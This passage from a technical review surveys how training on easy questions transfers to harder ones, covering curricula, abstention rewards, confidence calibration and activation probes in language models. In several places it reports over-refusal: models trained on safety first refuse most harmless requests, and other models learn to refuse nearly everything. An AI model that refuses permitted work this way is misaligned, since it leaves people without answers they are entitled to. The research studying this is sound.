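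When Llama-2-70B was given eight or ten worked examples in its prompt, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the benefit of hard ones for all six human measures of difficulty. The share fell when the gap in difficulty was wider. On college science and mathematics questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the benefit and third-grade examples 57%. Hase and colleagues think that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, so their difficulty matters little. When 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard questions did.

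Kordi and colleagues found much less transfer. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest on neighbouring groups. Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, did well on other easy groups but much worse from the sixth group up. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning.

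Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to how each study measured difficulty. Human and model measures of difficulty often differ, so a "hard" test based on school grades may not be very hard for a model. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their one model-based measure. But that measure counted the top 30% of questions as hard, whereas Kordi and colleagues could test the hardest 10% separately.

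The studies also used different baselines. If easy training and hard training each add one point of accuracy, easy training has recovered 100% of the benefit by the first study's measure, but it has barely improved on no training. This probably explains why, on the ARC science questions, Hase and colleagues found no difference between training on easy and hard examples, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training on any group.

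The studies also trained their models differently. Hase and colleagues either put a few examples in a prompt or lightly fine-tuned on 160. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights of models that had already learned to follow instructions, making five passes over the data, which may overwrite skills as well as draw them out. These differences explain much of the conflict in the evidence. Training on hard examples often adds little over training on easy ones when the gap in difficulty between training and test is moderate, but training on easy examples may not help at all when the gap is large. Neither study shows which design difference matters most.

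### Why abstention may not follow accuracy

Neither study measured abstention, and there is reason to expect it to transfer less well than accuracy. A model aiming for accuracy should work out the right answer and give it at every level, but how often it should abstain depends on the difficulty. It should answer nearly all grade-school problems and decline most Olympiad problems, so a model that keeps its grade-school habits will answer too many Olympiad problems.

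Accuracy can also improve while abstention gets worse. Suppose one model answers 100 hard questions and gets 30 right and 70 wrong, while another gets 27 right and 13 wrong and declines 60. The first model is more accurate, but if right answers score +1, wrong answers −1 and declined questions 0, it scores −40 and the second scores +14. Training that encourages attempts could make the second model behave like the first, and this would look like successful transfer if only accuracy were measured.

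Kordi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on easy questions sometimes lowers accuracy on much harder ones. The model then needs to abstain on more of those harder questions than before, but the easy training set contains no examples that show where its new limits are.

### Ordering questions by difficulty

Curriculum learning means presenting training examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps models solve harder problems than any they have trained on. They used arithmetic problems and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the rest always tell the truth. Because a program generated the problems, the researchers could set the difficulty exactly by choosing the number of reasoning steps, quantities provided or characters.

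They compared five training schedules, including random, easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed orders, and gave each the same number of updates. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems with 11 to 18 steps after reinforcement learning on problems with one to five steps.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
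| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training helped every model, but the order made almost no difference. The same was true of the other problem types, the other schedules and supervised fine-tuning. Mordig and colleagues note that order might still affect how quickly a model learns, which they did not measure.

Order can matter more for particular levels of difficulty than for the overall score. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), which also used reinforcement learning on logic problems, training in either order, easy to hard or hard to easy, favoured the kind of problem the models had seen last. Neither order matched uniform mixing overall. Mixing in 20% of earlier data helped mainly on problems from the easier or earlier stages.

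#### A curriculum that helped

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, found a benefit from starting with easy problems. They ranked a series of models from weakest to strongest and kept only problems that every model below some level failed and every model at or above it solved. That level became the problem's difficulty. They used three series: Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, six snapshots of one model during training, and one model with increasing numbers of examples in its prompt.

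The researchers then fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on these GSM8K problems. With all three series, easy-to-hard order gave higher test accuracy than random or reversed order, though the margin was smallest with the third. Each comparison used the same set of problems, so problem selection alone does not explain the gain. Easy-to-hard order also worked best on chess puzzles, where a model usually improved most when trained on puzzles one level above its own.

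This study may have found a benefit where Mordig and colleagues did not because the two measured difficulty differently. Inamdar and colleagues also tried ordering GSM8K problems by the number of solution steps, much as Mordig and colleagues had, and it worked less well than their own ordering. The two groups also used different tests. Inamdar and colleagues tested on new problems from the same dataset, whereas Mordig and colleagues tested on problems harder than the training set. A curriculum might help a model learn the kind of problem it trains on without helping it solve harder ones.

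#### Curricula and the temptation to quit

Neither study gave the model a safe alternative to answering, and theory suggests that the order of examples matters more when there is one. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple learner, not a language model, that must choose a number close to a target. Larger numbers take more effort, so zero is the safe option.

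When the learner receives useful feedback at any distance from the target, learning time grows only with the logarithm of that distance, and a curriculum hardly helps. When the learner is rewarded only very near the target, learning can take exponentially longer. The learner may also get stuck near zero for good, which Vastola and colleagues call "quitting". A good curriculum starts with an easy target that draws the learner away from zero, and makes the target harder to hit only once the learner is close enough to keep improving. If the target gets harder too early, the learner still quits.

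Abstaining resembles the safe option because it scores zero, while right answers to hard questions are rare. The theory therefore suggests starting with easy questions to keep a model answering, much as Bottman and Oblomkov's "generous, then cut" schedule does with rewards. The theory does not explain how to keep a model abstaining.

### RLAAR: a curriculum with a reward for abstaining

One study, *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), combines a curriculum with a reward for abstaining. It trains models for conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. Models often answer before they have all the information and then fail to recover from the mistake. The training method, RLAAR, rewards a model for solving the problem when it has every piece and for abstaining when some are missing.

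The training set contained 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems. Difficulty was the number of pieces, and it increased in three stages:

- The model first solves complete problems in a single turn. Its average reward over five steps becomes the baseline.
- Problems then arrive in two pieces. When the model's recent average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, the number of pieces rises by one, up to five.
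- Finally, the number of pieces varies at random for another 100 steps.

From the second stage on, 10% of the simulated conversations end with pieces of the problem missing. In these, the model gets a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. In the rest, it gets 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise.

After training, Qwen3-8B identified 73% of incomplete conversations as lacking information, up from 34%. The rate roughly doubled even on database and action tasks, which were not in the training set. When problems came in pieces, the trained model solved 75% as many as when it received all the pieces at once, up from 63% before training.

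#### The share of abstention examples

Li, Chen and colleagues varied the share of incomplete conversations for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. "Accuracy kept" is accuracy when the pieces are spread over several turns, as a percentage of accuracy when they are all given at once.

| Share of incomplete conversations | Accuracy kept | Abstained when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
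| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training without incomplete conversations made the model abstain less than before. Making 10% of the training conversations incomplete was enough for most of the improvement. Larger shares added some correct abstentions but greatly reduced accuracy. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model begins to abstain on everything. Similarly, the model in the TimeQA run refused constantly when half of its training questions were unanswerable, although here accuracy declined gradually.

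#### The pace of the curriculum

They also varied how well the model had to do before the number of pieces increased. The last column shows how many training steps the model needed to reach the final stage.

| Required share of baseline reward | Accuracy kept | Abstained when information was missing | Steps to final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 63.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| 60% | 40.9% | 47.6% | 40 |
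| 70% | 62.1% | 60.7% | 70 |
| 80% | 71.9% | 68.4% | 90 |
| 90% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 470 |
| 100% | 65.6% | 64.3% | over 1,000 |

A well-paced curriculum improved results on both measures, but one that moved too fast did worse than no curriculum. Part of the benefit may come from longer training. If every run continued for 100 steps after reaching the final stage, as in the standard set-up, the run without a curriculum had 100 steps in total and the 80% run had about 190. But length alone can't explain the results, because the 60% run was longer than the run without a curriculum and did worse on both measures.

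RLAAR shows that an easy-first curriculum and abstention can work together, but its training avoided the main risk, which is a long period in which abstaining is useless. Incomplete conversations made up a constant share of training from the two-piece stage onwards. The abstentions were also responses to missing information, and the model earned no reward for declining a complete problem that was too hard.

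### The order of two kinds of refusal training

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested the effect of training order directly, but they ordered the examples by type of refusal, not by difficulty. They fine-tuned three models to refuse questions beyond their knowledge, using Zhu and colleagues' method, and to refuse unsafe requests. They trained the models in both orders and with the two datasets mixed. The table shows results on TriviaQA and on harmless requests that look unsafe.

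| Model | Training order | Right | Wrong | Refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | knowledge, then safety | 57% | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | safety, then knowledge | 42% | 8% | 50% | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | mixed | 38% | 14% | 48% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | knowledge, then safety | 45% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | safety, then knowledge | 41% | 15% | 44% | 66% |
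| Qwen2.5-7B | mixed | 40% | 19% | 41% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | knowledge, then safety | 67% | 9% | 24% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | safety, then knowledge | 44% | 11% | 45% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | mixed | 43% | 16% | 41% | 36% |

Training on knowledge before safety gave the most correct answers and the fewest refusals of harmless requests in all three models. However, models trained on safety first refused 92 to 95% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 64 to 73% for those trained on knowledge first. Son and colleagues suggest that a model trained on safety first becomes reluctant to respond at all before knowledge training can teach it to refuse selectively.

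The final stage may have had the most influence. The safety data also taught models to answer harmless requests that look risky. Llama refused 12% of such requests after safety training alone and 60% after knowledge training alone, and each two-stage result was closer to the result of its last stage alone. The same was true of Qwen but not of Gemma.

Later training can also weaken abstention learned earlier. After knowledge training alone, Llama refused 63% of Natural Questions and got 21% wrong. When safety training followed, refusals fell to 41% and wrong answers rose to 35%. But Qwen's refusals hardly changed, and Gemma refused slightly more questions and gave fewer wrong answers.

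### Whether easy questions can remove abstention

Training on easy questions first might make a model lose the habit of abstaining before it reaches the questions on which it should abstain. With the common rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, the average reward for answering rises from 0.2 to 0.9 as the model's success rate on easy questions rises from 60% to 95%. Answering therefore earns increasingly more than abstaining, and training makes abstention rarer.

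When training reaches hard questions, the model can learn from the reward for abstaining only if it sometimes abstains. With eight responses to each question, the chance that at least one abstains is 57% if the model abstains 10% of the time, 8% if it abstains 1%, and 0.8% if it abstains 0.1%.

Easy questions continue to discourage abstention whenever it appears, even after the model has mastered them. *Actor-Curator* (2026) calculates that when responses are only right or wrong, the average size of the normalised advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 90% and zero at 100%, so a question has no effect when every response is right. But if seven responses are right and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets a normalised advantage of about −2.65. Pan and colleagues' variable reward, which penalises abstention on easy questions,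 would add to this pressure.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the same questions in different orders of difficulty and measured its abstentions on hard ones. Indirect evidence suggests that abstention develops slowly when it starts out rare. In *Mem-π* (2026), a model learns when to generate memories that could help with a task and when to abstain. When the probability of abstaining started at about 50%, the abstention rate settled within about 100 training steps. When it started near zero, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the same level. However, that model started without the habit, so the result doesn't show what happens to a model that learns to abstain and then loses the habit.

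*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two models to abstain on multiple-choice medical questions, and Qwen3-4B declined to answer 41% of them when the reward for abstaining was highest. The same approach failed on open-ended questions because the original models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

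Learning a skill first may have a similar effect. Zhang, Fan and colleagues used unanswerable questions to teach a search agent to refuse. The agent refused far less often after this training if it had first gone through a stage of example searches, and they describe the resulting agent as overconfident. The parallel is only partial, because the first stage taught a skill and did not consist of easier questions.

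Abstention need not decline as accuracy improves. During the training of *Abstain-R1*, correct answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones increased together. This supports including both kinds of question in the training mix, but provides little evidence about a training stage that contains only easy questions.

An easy-first order could also cause the opposite failure. If the questions in a later stage are so hard that answering all of them loses points, the model might stop answering easy questions too, as Che and colleagues' models did. Keeping some easy questions in the later stages would make this less likely, and including some hard ones in the first stage would let the model practise abstaining.

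Changing the penalty for drifting away from the original model might also help. This penalty compares the trained model with the original, and Che and colleagues show that reversing the direction of the comparison keeps the answer rate above a minimum. The same formula applies to abstaining, so the reversed penalty should also keep the abstention rate from falling to zero, provided the original model sometimes abstained.

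## Whether models' confidence follows difficulty

Training can teach a model to decline the right hard problems only if something in the model reflects their difficulty. Researchers can look for this signal in the model's stated confidence, which is the percentage it gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right, or in its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. The two can disagree because the activations may contain information about the model's chance of being right that doesn't appear in its reply.

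### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

The simplest explanation for overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is random error, without any bias. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 30% chance on a hard one. It always states one of these two figures as its confidence, but randomly picks the wrong one a fifth of the time. Its average confidence is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90% = 42% on hard questions, which is too high, and 78% on easy ones, which is too low. Errors can only move its confidence toward the other figure, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

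This noise alone is enough to make accuracy at a fixed threshold fall as the mix of questions gets harder. The table shows the effect for a system that answers only when the model states 90% confidence.

| Share of hard questions | Accuracy of answers given 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 90% | 48% |

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the hard-easy effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across all the tests, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. These tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which the type of question stays the same.

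Each LifeEval question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from American life tables. For the 1-year window, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year window, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest window (1 year) to the easiest (20 years), the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points and confidence by only 46.

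Models differ widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grows with difficulty. On their scale, a model scores about 1 if its confidence doesn't change with difficulty and 0 if its confidence follows difficulty fully. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, averaged 0.17. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053.

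However, LifeEval makes difficulty easier to judge, because each question states the width of the window. A model that knows roughly how long people live can work out that a 1-year window is hard to hit. Olympiad problems include no such cue, and a short one that looks easy may be the hardest on the exam.

### Training models to state their confidence

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model, to state its confidence on some kinds of arithmetic problem. It remained moderately well calibrated when tested on other kinds. Later studies used test questions that differed much more from the training questions.

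Most of these studies report expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An ECE of 0.20 means confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average. A low ECE does not guarantee that confidence discriminates well between right and wrong answers. A model that is right 40% of the time and always states 40% confidence has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of only 0.5.

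#### Confidence learned on easier questions

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to state their confidence. They sampled several answers to each training question, counted how often the most common one came up, and looked up how accurate answers with that much agreement usually were. They then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence.

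Their supplementary results allow a rough comparison between easier and harder questions. GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 49% of the TriviaQA test questions, 30% of MMLU-Pro and 21% of GSM8K. GSM8K is normally easy, but the prompt did not ask for working, and the researchers' selection of questions lowered accuracy further. The table compares training on TriviaQA, the easiest of the three, with training on the dataset being tested.

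| Tested on | Trained on | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.61 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.55 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.53 → 0.63 |

Training on TriviaQA brought more than half of the possible improvement in calibration on both harder sets, MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. It brought much less of the possible improvement in discrimination, and almost none on MMLU-Pro. The model's confidence fell in general, but the model didn't learn which of the harder questions it could answer. The GSM8K result is difficult to interpret because the model's accuracy on that set also fell, from 21% to 6%. Both harder sets also differ from TriviaQA in subject as well as difficulty.

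Training on all three sets together worked better. On new questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions, AUROC rose by 4 to 6 points. ECE fell for medicine and law but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 for misconceptions.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training a model to state its confidence as a percentage helps it pick which of two questions it is more likely to get right, and vice versa. Neither kind of training improved the other skill. Training on both together improved stated confidence beyond what either achieved alone. Deciding whether to abstain is another use of confidence, and these results give little reason to expect that a model trained to state accurate percentages will also decline the right questions.

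#### CALIBER

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used reinforcement learning and asked the model for its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem. After answering, it estimates the chance that this particular answer is right. The algorithm samples several responses to each problem and rewards the two estimates separately:

- The first estimate, p, earns 1 − (p − s)², where s is the share of all the sampled responses that were right.
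- The second estimate, q, earns 1 − (q − Y)², where Y is 1 if this answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

A right answer earns a further point, for the same reason as in Che and colleagues' reward.

The researchers trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested the second estimate on new problems from the same source and on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and GPQA, which is a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions.

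| Model and test | Accuracy after training | ECE, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.64 → 0.81 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.28 → 0.08 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.42 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.72 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.61 → 0.80 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.30 → 0.11 | 0.60 → 0.86 |
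| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.25 → 0.03 | 0.63 → 0.73 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.89 → 0.40 | 0.58 → 0.67 |

Calibration improved everywhere, but on GPQA the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC hardly changed (0.584 before training and 0.585 after). The model got 38% of GPQA answers right, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so its average confidence after training must have been between 29% and 48%. Its confidence therefore reflected its low accuracy on this kind of question, which is useful if a developer wants it to avoid GPQA altogether. But it was no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

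The larger model did improve its ranking on GPQA. But GPQA was also easier for it, so the difference between the models could come from their size or from how hard the questions were for each. On SimpleQA, both models remained badly overconfident. The smaller model's ECE of 0.30 implies an average confidence of about 35% if it was overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely given its 5% accuracy.

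Training the first estimate to predict the whole group's success seems to have improved calibration. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so that the first estimate had to predict a single answer's success and the second the whole group's, ECE rose on all three other test sets for both models. For the larger model on GPQA, it rose from 0.03 to 0.14. They suggest that estimating a problem's solvability in advance teaches the model to notice signs of difficulty, but did not test this directly.

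Rewarding only right answers, by contrast, raised the smaller model's ECE on GPQA from 0.42 to 0.61 and lowered its AUROC to 0.50, no better than chance. Training a model purely for accuracy may therefore remove whatever information its stated confidence contained.

#### CalibSFT

The CALIBER tests outside mathematics changed both the subject and the difficulty. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared sets of mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, an existing reinforcement learning method that rewards right answers and accurate confidence. The model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

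They trace this to the starting point. Before training, the three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces. If a model gives confidence value i with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J),

where uᵢ is the average reward for stating that value and J is the model's average reward overall.

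Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and states its confidence as either 95% or 30%. Stating 30% earns more reward on average, so training should encourage it. But the strength of this effect is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the probability that the model states 30%. The effect is therefore about 19 times weaker if the model states 30% once in a hundred responses than if it does so once in four. The same factor kept Che and colleagues' models from recovering once they rarely answered.

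The remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each problem and gave each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that problem and the response's own score, which was 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, its right answers get a target of 60% and its wrong ones 10%. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 20%, so they reflect the problem's difficulty while still separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then balanced the data so that every confidence value appeared equally often, and trained on the reasoning only when the answer was right.

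| Measure and training | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 85% | 48% | 43% |
| ECE, original model | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ECE, RLCR | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| ECE, CalibSFT then RLCR | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| AUROC, original model | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, RLCR | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, CalibSFT then RLCR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

CalibSFT cut the error on the two harder sets by about half, but it was still three times as large as on MATH-500. With DCPO, another reinforcement learning method, CalibSFT lowered ECE on MinervaMath from 0.29 to 0.09 but raised it on AIME 2026 from 0.10 to 0.15.

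After RLCR, the model was right on about half of both MinervaMath and AIME 2026, but its AUROC was 0.62 on MinervaMath and 0.94 on AIME, so discrimination did not simply decline with difficulty. AIME problems range from fairly approachable to extremely hard, which may explain some of the gap, because a wide spread makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart. The AIME figures are also less certain because an AIME set contains only a few dozen problems.

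This is encouraging for contest mathematics, since the trained model could tell quite reliably which AIME problems it had solved. But its training data covered a wide range of difficulty, including many problems that the original model never solved in 50 attempts. So the result shows that a model can learn to judge its answers to hard problems when its training includes such problems, but not whether training on easy problems alone would be enough.

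When the subject also changed, supervised training had the same weakness as in Steyvers and colleagues' study. On eight sets of general questions, CalibSFT alone reduced the original model's ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding reinforcement learning after CalibSFT raised AUROC to between 0.63 and 0.74, depending on the method.

### Reading confidence from activations

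A model may have information about its chances of answering correctly even if its stated confidence is unreliable. Researchers can look for this information with a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to the model's activations without changing the model. The activations at each layer are a long list of numbers that represents the question as the model processes it. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe predicts one outcome, such as a correct answer, and otherwise it predicts the opposite.

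One way to find the weights is to take the average h on questions the model gets right and subtract the average on those it gets wrong. Suppose h has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for right answers and (1, 2) for wrong ones. The weights are then (2, −1). A typical right answer scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 and a typical wrong one scores 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, so the midpoint, 2.5, is a natural threshold. A new question with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is above the threshold, so the probe predicts a right answer.

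In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question, without reference to any particular answer. The predictions partly generalized to new tasks, but they were less well calibrated there.

In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well a probe transfers compared with training the model itself. The task was to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question, so it concerns missing information rather than difficulty. They used four datasets, each with half its questions answerable and half unanswerable. Their probe used the difference between average activations, as in the example above. They also trained the model to make the judgment using LoRA, which adds a small number of adjustable weights. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B's judgments were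 right.

| Method | Same dataset as training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, no training | 71% | 71% |
| Linear probe | 83% | 80% |
| LoRA training | 91% | 69% |

LoRA training gave the best judgments on familiar data but did worse than no training on unfamiliar data, while the probe's performance fell only slightly. Part of the probe's advantage came from its threshold, which the researchers reset to the median score for each new dataset. This required no labels, but it relied on knowing that exactly half the questions were unanswerable, and a developer facing harder questions does not know what share the model will fail.

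The probe was also less reliable in a smaller model. In a separate comparison of five datasets, probes trained on one dataset and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.74 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a low of 0.47, which is no better than guessing. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.77.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether it does. The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of abstaining. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round, based on the probabilities of the four options, predicted abstention in the second far better than question difficulty did. After controlling for confidence, difficulty added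 almost nothing to the prediction. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

The researchers tested for a causal effect in Gemma 3 27B, whose activations they could change. They averaged its activations on 25 high-confidence questions and on 25 low-confidence ones, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference while the model processed new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the four answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

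This is good evidence that an internal signal controls abstention, but less clear evidence that the signal is confidence in the answer. The researchers sorted questions by the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and in abstaining, so the pattern they extracted could partly represent a general inclination to abstain. The 67% figure is also less informative than it seems, because the probability of the abstention option helps determine whether the model abstains.

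The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. As abstention fell, accuracy on the answered questions dropped only from 59% to 54%. If the push did not change the model's answers, the model was right on about 51% of the questions that it answered only in the high-confidence condition, so the questions it had declined were almost as easy for it as those it had answered.

GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence when it could choose whether to answer. It answered 43% of the questions and got 69% of those right, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. But its first-round confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, which implies that answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of at least 80%. The prompt may partly explain the gap, since it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which may have led the model to decline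 for reasons other than low confidence.

In another part of the study, the prompt told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, and the wording of the prompt affected the results. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that worked best. Confidence was presumably much the same under each wording, so the failure was in using it to decide when to abstain.

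### Trained abstention at two model sizes

Luo and colleagues examined where abstention breaks down after training. They attached a small network that edits a model's activations and trained it either to choose an answer or to abstain. They trained one version on αNLI, in which the model picks the likelier of two explanations for a pair of observations, and another on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In both datasets, the cases that called for abstention lacked necessary information.

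Abstention failed to transfer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The version trained on αNLI abstained too rarely, on 8% of the HellaSwag questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. The version trained on MuSiQue abstained too often, on 70% of the answerable HellaSwag questions and 91% of the answerable αNLI ones.

The αNLI version of the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 85% of the HellaSwag questions that lacked information. The MuSiQue version answered or abstained correctly on 68% of all HellaSwag questions. This rose to 74% when the researchers replaced the model's own decisions with a threshold on its probability of abstaining, set using HellaSwag. These probabilities ranked questions well throughout, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, so most of the loss came from the model's original threshold for abstaining.

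Even with a reset threshold, the training was not worthwhile on new data. The original model, with its threshold set the same way, made the right choice on 78% of the HellaSwag questions.

Training on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, with the same total number of examples, reduced the model's abstention rate on answerable HellaSwag questions from 27% to 10%. Resetting the abstention threshold afterwards brought no further gain. The variety in the training data apparently kept the model from learning a threshold that suited only one dataset.

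### Whether the signal or the response fails

If a model stops abstaining on harder problems, its confidence may still drop on those problems without leading to abstention, or its confidence may follow difficulty less closely than before. In the first case, a developer can measure the confidence directly and set a threshold for abstention outside the model, but no threshold helps in the second.

Several results favour the first explanation. The 7-billion-parameter model in Luo and colleagues' study ranked questions well but set its cutoff for answering in the wrong place, and GPT-4o's confidence contained far more information than it used when deciding whether to abstain. Che and colleagues' models, which learned to refuse almost everything, were still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer questions they knew well. But these experiments involved missing information or factual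 recall, and none tested problems that were too hard because of the reasoning required.

Some evidence for the second explanation comes from harder questions. In Finlay and colleagues' study, the smaller model's confidence separated correct from incorrect GPQA answers only slightly better than chance, both before and after training. Training on TriviaQA barely improved this separation for GPT-4.1-mini on MMLU-Pro. Cheang and colleagues found that some factual errors produce activations much like those of correct answers, so even a good probe would miss them.

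The small model in the GPQA test might still have had a usable confidence signal that its stated percentage did not reflect. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that activations just before the answer held more information about confidence than either the model's stated confidence or its answer probabilities. Training a probe on activations from easy problems and testing it on hard ones would help show whether the small model lacked the signal or only failed to state it, provided the hard set includes enough problems that the model solves.

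Current evidence shows both failures, and which is more common probably depends on the model and the type of question. When the dataset changes, small models more readily lose the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Larger models often keep that ability, as on AIME after training that included hard problems, but their confidence is too high overall, so a threshold chosen on easy questions lets too many wrong answers through.

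## Reward models that score harder problems than they were trained on

To decide whether a model should answer, developers can use the model's own confidence or a reward model, which they train to score another model's outputs. Some reward models score a whole response, while process reward models score each step of a solution. Labels are scarce for hard problems, so a reward model often has to score solutions to harder problems than it saw in training.

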